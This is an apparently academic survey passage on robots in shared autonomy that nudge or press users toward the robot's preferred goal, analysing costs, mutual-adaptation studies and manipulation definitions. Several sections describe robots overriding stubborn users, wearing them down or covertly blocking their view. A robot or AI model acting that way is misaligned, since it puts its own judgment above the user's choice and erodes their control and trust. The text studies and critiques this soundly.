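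Suppose a task has ten rounds. The cost of assistance is proportional to the disagreement between user and robot, and is 2 per round when they disagree fully. The robot can also push the user towards its own goal. Each push costs 3 and halves the disagreement from the next round on. The table compares a robot that pushes in each of the first three rounds with one that gives static assistance, which never tries to change the user's mind.

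| Round | Disagreement | Assistance cost | Influence effort | Total so far, three pushes | Total so far, static |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.5 | 3 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0 | 12.75 | 8 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0 | 13.25 | 12 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0 | 13.5 | 14 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 0 | 14.25 | 20 |

Over ten rounds, the three pushes reduce the total from 20 to 14.25. The running total is lower with the pushes than without them only from round 7 onward, so in a task of six rounds or fewer the robot would have done better not to push.

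In general, let c be the assistance cost per round at full disagreement, e the cost of a push, r the fraction of the disagreement that remains after each push, k the number of pushes and N the number of rounds. Then

total = k·e + c·(1 − r^k)/(1 − r) + c·r^k·(N − k)

The terms are the influence effort, the assistance cost during the pushes, and the assistance cost afterwards.

Three pushes are better than none, but two are better still. Each push adds 3 to the robot's total loss and reduces the loss in later rounds. The first push saves 1 in each of the nine rounds that follow, or 9 altogether, and the second saves 4. The third saves only 1.75, less than the 3 it adds, because little disagreement is left to remove and only seven rounds remain. A robot that stopped after two pushes would have a total loss of 13. The third push would be worthwhile only in a task of more than 15 rounds.

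The result also depends on how readily the user responds. If each push removes only 10% of the disagreement, the ten-round total rises to about 24.6, and the three pushes lower the total only if the interaction lasts at least 19 rounds. A single push would reduce disagreement by 1.8 over ten rounds, which is less than the effort it takes, so the robot should not push this user. A designer who assumed a more responsive user would expect the three pushes to save 5.75, but they would add about 4.6 to the total.

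### Users who don't respond, or don't stay persuaded

It is rarely clear in advance whether a user will respond to the robot's pushes. Suppose half of users respond as in the table and half never respond. Three pushes have a total cost of 14.25 with a responsive user and 29 with an unresponsive one. The average is about 21.6, which is worse than static assistance. If the robot instead stops after one failed push, the cost with an unresponsive user drops to 23 and the average to about 18.6.

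Stopping after one failed push makes influence worth trying with a much less responsive group of users. It beats static assistance if more than about 34% of them respond, whereas always pushing three times requires more than 61%. Estimating each user's adaptability would help further, because the robot could avoid pushing people who are unlikely to switch.

However, the rule assumes that the robot can tell immediately whether a push has worked. In the earlier two-tray calculation, a user who was 80% sure of the left tray needed three steps of a moderately strong push before favouring the right one, and kept giving full-strength input to the left until then. After the first push, this user's inputs would have looked identical to those of someone who would never respond. If the robot needs two pushes to distinguish these users, the average cost is about 20.1, which eliminates the advantage.

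The example also assumes that the effect of a push lasts, but driving studies give reason to doubt this. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) reports that people yielded to an autonomous car less often over repeated encounters, and cites earlier driving research in which robots quickly lost their influence.

Suppose the agreement the robot has gained fades by a fifth each round after it stops pushing. The ten-round total for a responsive user is then about 19.6, and the pushes produce a net saving only in round 10. A longer task would hardly help, because three pushes can lower the total by at most about 2.25. If the gain faded by more than about 27% per round, the pushes would never produce a net saving, however long the task lasted. The robot could push again from time to time, but each repeat would have to save at least as much effort as it added, and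 the users in the driving studies became harder to influence with practice.

### Whose costs the total includes

The total so far leaves out the burden of each push on the user, who may feel the arm pull against their hand or have to correct an unwanted motion. If that burden adds 2 per push, three pushes bring the total for the responsive user to 20.25, and the advantage over static assistance disappears. A single push would still be better than static assistance, with a total of 16. But if half of users never respond, even one push brings the average total to 20.5.

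A fair comparison also counts the user's effort under static assistance, where they have to steer against a robot that disagrees with them. If that effort adds 1 per round at full disagreement, the static total rises to 30 and the total for three pushes rises to about 22.9, so pushing is again the better choice. A designer can therefore reverse the answer twice by choosing which of the user's burdens to count.

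Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, give a more complete account for household robots. They calculate how much the robot changes the value of the goals the user achieves (ΔV) and the combined cost to the user and the robot (ΔC), compared with having no robot. The robot's presence is worth ΔV − ΔC. Researchers often set the robot's own cost to zero because wear and battery charge are small next to human effort. ΔC then includes only the user's costs, which depend on physical effort, the bother of dealing with the robot, and whether the user would have enjoyed doing the job. These costs differ from person to person and are hard to measure.

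Even if influence beats static assistance, it may not beat leaving the user alone. In the example, the 20 comes from ten rounds of disagreement between the user and the robot. With the robot switched off, there would be no disagreement, though the user would have to do all the steering. By Patel and Chernova's standard, the outcome the robot is pushing for also has to be better for the user, and by enough to justify the effort. That is plausible when the other tray is full, but much less so when the dispute is over a direct or a roundabout path to a cup.

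Patel and Chernova also found that methods can look helpful only because the test ignores the user's reactions. They tested household robots with a large language model simulating a user who adapted to what the robot did. Methods that had done well against recorded behaviour did badly in this test, and some created more work than they saved. A language model only roughly approximates a person, but unlike a recording, it can react to the robot.

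### Helping users find out what they like

Early effort can also go into helping users learn their own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) builds on a standard problem in which a player has a limited number of pulls on slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. The player has to divide those pulls between trying new arms and returning to the best one so far. In the paper, each arm is an option, such as a way of arranging a desk, and its payout is how much the user likes it, which the user can learn only by trying it.

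In each round the user asks for an arm. The robot intercepts the request and pulls that arm or another one, and the user sees the payout. The robot sees the requests but never the payouts. The aim is to minimize regret, the total amount by which the chosen arms fall short of the best one:

regret = Σ_t (μ* − μ(a_t))

where μ* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(a_t) that of the arm pulled in round t.

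A robot that takes the user's requests at face value can do harm. Chan and colleagues consider a bandit problem with two arms, where the user already knows the average payout of one. The user always asks for the arm that has paid best so far, and the robot always pulls the arm the user has requested most often. If both settle on the known arm after some bad luck with the other, they stay there for good, even if the other arm is better. The user gets no new evidence about the other arm, and each repeated request gives the robot more reason to pull the known one.

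In the main experiment there were four arms and 50 rounds, and each arm paid either 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability. The users were simulated and followed one of five learning strategies. For each strategy, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist, then tried it on the other strategies too. They also trained a robot on the assumption that the user already knew the best arm and merely made occasional mistakes. The table gives the change in total reward over the 50 rounds:

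| How the simulated user learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the user already knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the best arm so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Keeps an arm after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gives extra credit to arms it is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
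| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The user who switches after every loss gains the most from the right help. This user plays poorly alone, because they abandon even the best arm whenever it gives no reward. But the robot can tell from their next request exactly what the last reward was, so it can learn for both of them. With assistance, this user's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without assistance.

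The early investment is easiest to see in a variant where the robot moves first, either pulling an arm itself or letting the user choose. The trained robot began by pulling all the arms about equally, which gave the user a good idea of each. It then watched the user choose, and in the remaining rounds pulled the arm that seemed best. When Chan and colleagues trained the robot for a user who already knew the best arm, it skipped the equal pulls at the start. The user loses some payouts during exploration but also collects the later gains, so there is no question of whose losses to count.

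As in the example with pushes, the benefit depends on how well the robot's model fits the user. A robot trained for the user in the third row of the table reduced the reward of the user in the first row by 2.18. The robot trained for the first user, however, also helped the next three. Nobody has established which of these strategies, if any, resembles how people learn what they like. Chan and colleagues name the simplicity of their simulated users as a main limitation.

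A related experiment did involve people. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 online participants played a game with six arms and 30 pulls. They named their choice, saw a program's suggestion, and then pulled whichever arm they wanted. They switched to the suggestion only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions did affect their choices in later rounds.

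The most successful program explored early and became greedier as the game went on. It scored each arm by

average payout so far + γ·√(2 ln n / n_i)

where n is the number of the current pull, n_i is the number of times anyone has pulled arm i, and γ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the game. The second part favours arms that are still unfamiliar. Alone, this program had a regret of 22, against 23 for the same program with γ fixed at 1 and 23 for unassisted people. Yet people paired with it did better than either they or the program did alone, and beat those paired with the fixed version by an average of 6 points.

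This delayed effect counts against the rule of stopping after one failed push. People immediately followed almost none of the suggestions in the game, so a robot using the rule would have given up on most participants after the first one. But a suggestion on a screen is much weaker than a pull on a shared arm, and the experiment doesn't show how long people take to respond to force.

### Acting so that the user reveals their goal

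A robot can also make an early effort to find out what the user wants, most simply by asking. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks a question only if the information is worth the interruption. The penalty for interrupting is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from pestering the user. The robot measures its uncertainty as the entropy of its belief over goals. It compares this entropy with the penalty multiplied by the highest value the entropy can take, which is the logarithm of the number of plausible goals. With two trays and an invented penalty of 0.5, the robot would consider asking as long as it was less than about 89% sure which tray the user wanted.

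A robot can also put early effort into actions that help it learn the user's goal. In work by Ghose and colleagues, the robot steers people to points where their next step reveals their goal. In the kitchen version, it scores each possible plan on how widely useful its actions are across the recipes the user might be making (weight 1) and how much the plan is likely to change its belief about the user's goal (weight 10). The researchers chose these weights by trial. The two scores have different scales, so the ratio doesn't mean that information matters ten times as much as progress.

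Suppose the user might be making either a parfait or oatmeal. The robot fetches a spoon, which both dishes need. The user then gets either the sugar or the salt, which shows which dish they are making. *I've Changed My Mind*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, used this idea too. In it, the robot took actions that were useful for many goals and left the user the actions that distinguished between them.

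Ghose and colleagues ran simulations with 30 recipes and three trials of each. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. They counted the extra steps that each method caused:

| Method | Extra steps |
| --- | --- |
| Balances useful actions against information | 0.70 |
| Seeks the largest change in the robot's belief, with a reward for following its best guess | 7.02 |
| Looks for revealing moments but ignores what has happened so far | 9.46 |
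| Updates its belief and helps with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The successful method usually identified the right recipe within the first third of the task and stopped making wrong guesses by about the middle. It wasted little effort in doing so, because an early action such as fetching a spoon is useful whichever dish the user wants. The method in the second row wasted more effort because it tended to take very specific actions early, such as fetching an onion for someone who was making a smoothie, which were no use when the guess was wrong.

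On a physical robot, the new method took one extra step to make a kale and tomato smoothie and three to make a parfait with nuts and chocolate, while the alternatives took between seven and ten. One of the researchers played the user both times, so these runs show that the method works on a robot but are weak evidence of how other people would respond.

The second task, a game of hide-and-seek, involves a more obvious sacrifice. The robot is the seeker and has to work out which of several routes the hider is following. It shows itself briefly, which makes the hider dodge, then moves out of sight and lets the hider return to the planned route at a spot that reveals which route it is. Holding back briefly saved time within a single game. In real-world trials, again with a researcher controlling the hider, this seeker needed 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. A seeker that simply tried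 to close the distance needed 24 more, and one that explored at random needed 39 more.

These results depend on users who act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. The simulated cooks also had to act on each turn and could not repeat a step. A real cook might wait to see what the robot was doing, and the robot would then learn nothing from that turn.

### Learning a goal and changing it

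Learning the user's goal and changing it both take extra effort early and reduce effort later. Learning the goal helps because the robot stops assisting with the wrong thing, while changing it helps because the user stops resisting.

An informative action and a push are therefore worth most in opposite situations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot is unsure which of two trays the user wants. Helping with the wrong one carries a penalty of 2 per round, and helping with the right one carries none. An informative action carries a penalty of 3 and reveals the goal from the next round. At even odds, guessing leads to an average total penalty of 10 over ten rounds, and the informative action reduces it to 4. If the robot is already 90% sure, the total is only 2 with guessing and 3.2 with the informative action. The informative action stops being worthwhile when the robot is about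 83% sure. A push can help most when the robot is certain that the user wants the other tray.

This calculation assumes that the robot wouldn't learn the goal just by watching. With a joystick it usually would, since the user supplies new evidence many times a second, which is why Javdani and colleagues saw no need for actions that only gather information. A kitchen robot has more reason to take such actions, because it sees only one user action per turn and many of those are common to several recipes.

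The two also have different effects when the robot is wrong about what is best. An informative action leaves the decision with the user, so a robot that wrongly expected the left tray will find out. A push towards the wrong tray lowers the disagreement as much as a push towards the right one, so the totals of 14.25 and 20 would be the same if a faulty sensor had misled the robot. The robot in the bandit experiments falls between the two. It changes what users ask for, but only by letting them experience payouts it doesn't control, so users will still stop asking for an option they dislike.

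Recent theory gives a further reason to keep the two apart. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a user and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The user's preference can change every round, and the assistant sees only what the user does and how well each round turns out. The paper gives learning rules for both, with a guarantee that over T rounds their total reward falls short of about 63% of the best fixed pair of policies' total by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is settled before the first round, so that nothing the assistant does can affect it.

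Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when the user's preferences can depend on earlier rounds. Their proof allows for an adversary who picks each preference to make the assistant's job as hard as possible. A user who drifts towards whichever tray the arm favours is much more predictable, so a robot might learn to assist them quite well. But a designer can't apply a guarantee for learning a user's preferences to a robot that is also changing them.

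## Deciding when to press for a better goal and when to yield

Whether a better goal is worth pressing for depends on how likely the user is to adopt it, which a robot can rarely predict. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) estimates this likelihood while it helps. In this approach, called mutual adaptation, the robot presses for the goal it rates as better while the user seems willing to follow, and helps with the user's own goal once the user has shown that they will insist on it.

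In the task, a user guides a robot arm with a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. The user heads for the left bottle, but the robot has a reason to start with the right one. For instance, the left bottle might be too heavy, or the robot might be less certain of its position. The user can push the joystick left, right or forward, and the robot can move the arm in the same directions. Only the robot's actions move the arm, so the joystick affects it only through what the robot infers from the user's input. When the robot is confident that it and the user have the same goal, it copies the user's input. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

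### A user who may follow the robot

The robot's model of the user is the bounded-memory adaptation model, which came from earlier work on a person and a robot carrying a table together. It assumes that people don't go over the whole history of an interaction before each decision, but react to the last k steps. From those steps the user works out which goal g_R the robot is pursuing:

P(g_R | last k steps) ∝ p(a_R(t−k+1) | x(t−k+1), g_R) · … · p(a_R(t) | x(t), g_R)

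If that goal differs from their own, the user switches to it with probability α, called the user's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. (The arbitration formula used the same letter for the robot's share of control, which is a different quantity.) A user with α = 0 never gives up their goal, and a user with α = 1 switches at the first disagreement.

The user can follow the robot only if they can tell where it is going. Suppose the robot is four times as likely to step right if its goal is the right bottle as it is if its goal is the left one. After one step right, a user who remembers only the last step is 80% sure that the goal is the right bottle, so with α = 0.75 they switch with a probability of 60%. If the robot instead steps forward, which suits both bottles equally, the probability is about 38%. A user who remembers three steps would be over 98% sure after three steps right,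 and would switch with a probability of about 74%. Nikolaidis and colleagues set k, the number of steps remembered, to 1 because most of their participants who changed their preference did so in response to the robot's previous action.

The model assumes that users can at least roughly interpret the arm's motion. *Legible Shared Autonomy* gives an example in which they couldn't, because the most efficient path towards a tissue could also lead towards a cup.

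### Estimating adaptability and the goal together

The robot knows neither the user's goal nor their adaptability, so it keeps a joint belief over both. After each input it updates this belief:

b_new(α, g′) ∝ p(u | x, g′) · Σ_g P(g′ | g, α, a_R) · b_old(α, g)

This resembles Jain and Argall's filter, but the probability of a switch depends on what the robot has just done and on how adaptable the user is. Adaptability takes one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) and stays constant throughout the task.

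The robot has to estimate the user's goal and adaptability together because the same input can mean different things. Suppose it starts with equal odds on the five adaptability values, which average 50%, and every motion reveals its goal perfectly. The robot moves right, and the user then pushes right. If the user had been pushing left, they have switched, and the robot's estimate of their adaptability rises to 75%. If the robot had no information about which bottle the user wanted, the user may have wanted the right-hand one all along, and the estimate rises only to 58%.

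Other designs start with different odds that the user will adapt. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) initially assumes that the user is fully adaptable, so the robot begins by pressing for the better goal. The design still needs to give stubborn users some initial probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) took the starting odds from data. They calculated each person's adaptability as the number of times the person switched to the robot's strategy divided by the number of disagreements, so someone who gave in at the fourth disagreement had an adaptability of 0.25.

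The bottle task was small enough for a standard solver to find a good approximate policy. It had 52 observable states, two goals and five levels of adaptability, which makes 520 combinations. The number of observable states grows quickly with the number of possible robot actions if the user remembers more than a step or two.

### What disagreement costs

When a person and a robot carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table stays where it is. A robot designed to finish quickly therefore has a reason to give in to a stubborn partner. That reason is absent with a shared arm, which moves whether or not the user agrees. A robot that only maximized task performance would always go to the better bottle and ignore the joystick.

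Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each step on which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the user's. The penalty represents lost trust, which they warn may lead people to stop using the robot. It is proportional to how sure the user would be of the disagreement, so a step forward, which is consistent with reaching for either bottle, is penalized half as much as a step that clearly contradicts the user.

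The robot's reward was 11 for reaching the better bottle, 10 for the other, and −0.32 for each step of full disagreement with the user. Ignoring discounting, the extra reward of 1 for the better bottle outweighs three steps of full disagreement (−0.96) but not four (−1.28). If the user will never switch, pressing on is worthwhile only when the robot is within three steps of the better bottle.

If the user might switch, the robot can also press for one step to see whether they do. This carries a penalty of 0.32 and gains 1 with probability α, so it is worthwhile if α is above 0.32. In general, the threshold is the penalty divided by the gain.

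The robot's estimate of α falls each time the user refuses to follow. The table below assumes that the five values are equally likely at first, that the robot recognizes every refusal, and that it can yield at any point without further penalty.

| Refusals so far | Chance that the user never switches | Chance of a switch after the next disagreement | When pressing on is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
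| 0 | 20% | 50% | At any distance |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | Within four steps of the robot's bottle |
| 2 | 53% | 17% | Within three steps |
| 3 | 64% | 12% | Within three steps |

Far from the bottles, this robot gives up after one refusal, much like the earlier rule of stopping after one failed push. Near the bottle it is pressing for, it doesn't yield at all, because the disagreement will soon be over.

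Simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues show the same effect. Over 1,000 runs, more adaptable simulated users reached the better bottle more often. But the average reward was above 10 even for users who never adapt (α = 0), so some of them reached a bottle they had never agreed to. These users had pushed forward at first, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, it was close to its own bottle and kept going. A user who starts with a neutral movement can therefore lose the choice, however firmly they insist afterwards.

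The robot's behaviour also depends on numbers that were not based on measurements of trust. If the better bottle were worth 12 instead of 11, the robot would override a stubborn user for up to six steps, and would test any user with an adaptability above 0.16. Without the penalty, or with α fixed at 1, it would always go to the bottle it preferred. With α fixed at 0 and equal rewards for both bottles, it would always follow the user.

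### The experiment with 51 participants

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the mutually adaptive robot with these two extremes. They recruited 51 people locally and assigned each to one robot. After two practice sessions, participants chose which bottle they wanted the robot to pick up first, and the researchers then defined the other bottle as the better one. Everyone did the task three times and answered a questionnaire on a five-point scale.

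| Condition | What the robot did | Participants | How many went to the robot's bottle | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | Always went to its own bottle | 18 | All, since they had no choice | Lowest |
| Mutual adaptation | Pressed or yielded, depending on the user | 16 | 9 in the last trial, 12 at least once | 3.94 out of 5 |
| One-way adaptation | Followed the user | 17 | 2 at least once | Highest, but not significantly above mutual adaptation |

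The robot's behaviour probably caused most of the switching. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed bottles, and only one of those who changed under mutual adaptation gave a reason unrelated to the robot. The exact rate under mutual adaptation is much less certain, because 9 switches among 16 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to about three quarters.

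Performance was the average reward over the three trials, with 11 for reaching the robot's bottle and 10 for the other. It was significantly higher with mutual adaptation than with one-way adaptation (p = 0.001), and higher still with no adaptation (p < 0.001). But the robot's bottle counted as better only because the participant had not chosen it at first, so the reward measures how often the arm went against their first choice. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a summary of this line of research, acknowledges that the robot that ignores the user achieves the best performance "by definition". The experiment shows that people will follow a robot to a different goal, but it can't show that they benefited.

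### Did the robot keep people's trust?

Participants trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010) and rated their collaboration with it higher (p = 0.017). Their trust did not differ significantly from that of people whose robot always followed them. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that mutual adaptation kept trust high.

The average of 3.94 supports the claim that trust was high, but not that it was as high as it would have been with a robot that complied. The researchers had predicted lower trust under mutual adaptation, and the average was indeed lower. The standard error with mutual adaptation was 0.18. If ratings in the other group varied similarly, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

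The instructions also complicate the comparison. In the two adaptive conditions, the researchers told participants that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. This warning may make people more forgiving when the arm goes the wrong way, and may also encourage them to go along with the robot. An assistive arm at home would not come with such a warning unless the designer added one. The paper doesn't mention warning the people whose robot always ignored them, although they needed it most, so part of their lower trust may have come from surprise.

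A follow-up study tested trust in a more suitable way. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues had 151 people carry a virtual table through a door with a robot, online, by clicking on which way to turn it. The robot's strategy was better for a real reason, since its forward-facing sensor could then see the exit, but participants didn't know this. The robot could press for its strategy by turning the table and, depending on the condition, by speaking:

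| What the robot could do | Participants who adapted |
| --- | --- |
| Turn the table only | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command did significantly better than either alternative. The difference between the other two was not significant.

The researchers compared trust using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin, here half a point on a five-point scale. The data ruled out such a difference between commands and turning alone, which is much better evidence of similar trust than a nonsignificant difference. The test did not establish equivalence for the robot that claimed to know the best way, and the researchers concluded that this robot failed to retain trust. That conclusion isn't justified, because failing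 to show equivalence doesn't show that a difference exists.

The 100% figure would probably not carry over to a shared arm. In the table task, a person who resisted the robot made no progress, so giving in was also the quickest way to finish.

### If the robot prefers the wrong bottle

The robot in the bottle task is uncertain about the user's goal and adaptability, but not about which bottle is better. Like the planner of Tian and colleagues, it cannot learn from a user who knows more than it does. When the user refuses, the robot lowers its estimate of α but leaves the values of 11 and 10 unchanged.

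The robot stops pressing after enough refusals, so a mistaken robot usually does little harm to a stubborn user who makes their choice clear early. It harms adaptable users, who follow it to the wrong bottle. In a sense this happened in the experiment, where 12 of 16 people went along at least once with a robot that had no real reason for its choice.

A designer can allow for the robot's mistakes by reducing the expected gain from a switch. Suppose the robot is right with probability q, and a switch to the wrong bottle loses as much as a switch to the right one gains. The expected gain from a switch is then 2q − 1 instead of 1. If the user has a 50% chance of switching, pressing for one step is worthwhile only if the robot is at least 82% sure. Even if the user is certain to switch, the robot has to be at least 66% sure.

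The robot could also treat refusals as evidence against its view, as suggested earlier for that planner. Suppose it starts out 90% sure it is right, and that users refuse half the time when it is right but always refuse when it is wrong, because they know it is wrong. The robot should then be 82% sure after one refusal, 69% after two and 53% after three, when switching offers almost no expected gain. Real users don't always know when the robot is wrong, so each refusal should lower its confidence by less.

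A user's decision to follow the robot is not good evidence that the robot was right. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people collected bricks of different values with a humanoid robot. On the first move there were two bricks of the highest value, one visible and one hidden from the participant. Taking the visible one carried no risk. When the robot pointed to the hidden one, participants took that instead about 30% of the time. The paper suggests that they trusted the robot too much, or that they wanted to be kind to it.

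### Whether yielding is a change of mind

The bounded-memory model treats a user who follows the robot as having changed goals, though they may only have given in, as in the tray example, perhaps to get the task over with or because they expect the robot to win anyway. The disagreement penalty stops once they push right, so the robot's total is the same whether it has persuaded them or worn them down.

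The results of the bottle study fit several explanations. Twelve people went to the robot's bottle at least once, but only nine did so in the last trial, so three had yielded only temporarily before going back to their first choice. The other nine may have come to prefer the robot's bottle, or may have just kept giving in. Many participants probably had no strong preference to begin with, since the bottles stood symmetrically and nothing depended on the choice. People who want a particular drink might be much less adaptable.

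Comments from the table study suggest that people can comply without being convinced. One participant, whose robot had claimed to know the best way, wrote that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". When the researchers replaced "I think I know the best way" with "I know the best way", 90% of participants adapted, but several still said that the robot was wrong or that it only believed it was right. To find out whether someone's goal has changed, researchers would need more than the inputs that person gave under pressure. They could, for example, let the person choose again without the robot.

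### What later work adds

Adaptability reduces a user's whole response to the robot to one number. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, use a set of complete strategies instead. The simplest user ignores the robot. The robot's first strategy is the best response to that user, the next user's strategy is the best response to that robot, and so on through five levels of user. During the task, the robot predicts how the system would move under each user strategy j and measures the error ρ_j. It then updates

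R_j,new = λ · R_j,old + ρ_j, with P(j) ∝ exp(−β R_j)

A λ below 1 makes old errors fade, though the reported simulations used λ = 1 and forgot nothing.

In one simulated task, planning for the full range of likely strategies reduced the robot's accumulated cost by 40% compared with planning for the likeliest one alone. This approach required the least effort from the robot but the most from the user. The method assumes that the robot knows the user's goal and that the goal never changes, so the robot's reduced effort doesn't count as yielding. The method might still help a robot recognize someone who steers hard only because they aren't counting on its help, and avoid mistaking them for someone who wants a different goal. But the robot's estimates of the user's strategy could be slow. One simulated user of a two-jointed arm used one strategy 83% of the time, yet the robot put its probability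 at only 36% after a minute, by which time a reach for a bottle would be over. All the users were simulated, and their inputs came from the same set of strategies that the robot was choosing between.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, consider yielding in a more literal sense, as handing over control. At any moment either the user or the robot has full control. If the user tries to override the robot, this costs H in attention and effort, and they go through with it with probability p. If having the user in control would save an amount D, trying is worthwhile when

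p · D > H, or D > H / p

This has the same form as the condition for pressing in the bottle task, with a certain cost now and a possible gain later.

The robot can also agree to hand over, which costs an extra amount A but makes the transfer certain. Suppose D is 3, H and A are both 1, and the user overrides only a quarter of the time. An attempt to override then saves 0.75 on average and costs 1, so it isn't worthwhile, but an agreed handover saves 3 and costs 2, so it is. A robot that offers to yield therefore helps most when users seldom assert themselves, whereas the bottle robot waits for users to refuse. Banik and Hovakimyan tested their method on the altitude of a simulated drone and left measuring p in real people to future work. Their method also gives the user and the robot the same objective, so the two may disagree about who should steer but not about the goal.

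A robot that is willing to yield must also recognize what the user is insisting on. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that this can be impossible for a robot that infers goals in the standard way. In the paper's example, two blocks are in place, and the user adds one more before the robot adds another. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

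A user who wants the wide shape has to place it at the side. A user who wants the tall shape can do either, so a robot that thinks people ignore its reactions expects them to choose the side half the time. If b is its initial belief in the wide shape, then after a block at the side its belief is at most

b_new = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, this comes to 33%. The robot still estimates that the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the user puts their block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the tall shape is above two-thirds, no move by the user leads to the wide one.

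The robot can solve this problem by assuming that users choose their actions partly as signals. A user who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. If the user is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. The same reasoning might help in the bottle task, where the robot learned nothing from a push forward and some stubborn users did not get their choice as a result. Users could reliably insist if they knew that the robot would treat an early push to the left as a firm request.

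These results come from calculations with a fixed goal and no participants. Critics argue that this kind of inference depends too heavily on whether users intend to signal. The paper replies that even if its model of the user is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. But that control does little to help someone who wants the tall shape and places a block without thinking about how the robot will interpret it. Half the time they will put it at the side, and the robot will build the wrong shape.

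## Setting limits on how a robot may influence its user

A robot that can estimate how readily a user will switch goals can also work out the easiest way to make them switch. The disagreement penalty in the bottle task doesn't prevent this, because it ends as soon as the user gives in, whatever the reason. A designer who wants to limit planned influence has to decide which methods the robot may use, and whether to judge the result by what the user wanted before the influence or after it.

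### Four ways to move a user to the other tray

Suppose the user is steering towards the left tray, but the robot's plan favours the right one. The robot could show the user that the left tray is full by switching on a warning light above it. It could make the right tray easier to reach by turning the gripper to the angle needed there. It could resist the user's steering by pulling to the right until the user gives in. Or it could exploit what the user forgets or cannot see, for example by holding the arm where it blocks the user's view of the left tray.

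| Method | User's information | User's options | User's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing that the left tray is full | Gains a fact they can check | Same as before | Unchanged |
| Making the right tray easier to reach | Same as before | The right tray takes less effort | Unchanged, if the left tray gets no harder to reach |
| Resisting until the user gives in | Learns that the robot disagrees, but not why | The left tray takes more effort or becomes unreachable | Lower for as long as the robot resists |
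| Exploiting what the user forgets or cannot see | Stays incomplete or gets worse | Same as before, but the user may overlook some | Seems unchanged, though the robot has shaped the choice |

If a faulty sensor triggers the warning light, the user can look at the tray, see that it has room and carry on. The user has no similar way to check whether a pull to the right is mistaken.

Making one tray easier to use can create resistance to using the other. If the robot has already turned the gripper to suit the right tray, the angle may be wrong for the left one, and the user then has to turn it back. A designer can check for this by measuring whether the left tray takes more effort than it would without assistance.

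In the bounded-memory model, a user who remembers only the robot's last action treats every disagreement as a new one, so the robot gets repeated chances to make them switch. With an adaptability of 0.25, the chance that the user has switched at least once is 68% after four attempts and 94% after ten. A robot could insist on its choice for one step, give way, and insist again later without the user noticing a pattern.

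Different definitions of manipulation classify these methods differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which concerns language models, distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which is often covert and exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments. By this definition, the warning light is persuasion and hiding the tray is manipulation. An open pull on the arm is closer to force than to either.

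*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a broader test, the indifference criterion. Under this test, influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and its form isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The planner of Tian and colleagues pushes to the right because doing so raises its expected reward, so it fails the test even when the left tray is full. The kitchen robot of Ghose and colleagues arguably fails too, since it fetches a spoon to make the user's next step informative. But that robot leaves the choice of recipe to the user, and a designer might reasonably allow it. The criterion also excludes accidental influence, so a static robot that pushes someone off course by mistake is not manipulative, even if it causes them a lot of trouble. A designer therefore can't decide what to permit just by asking whether the influence is manipulative.

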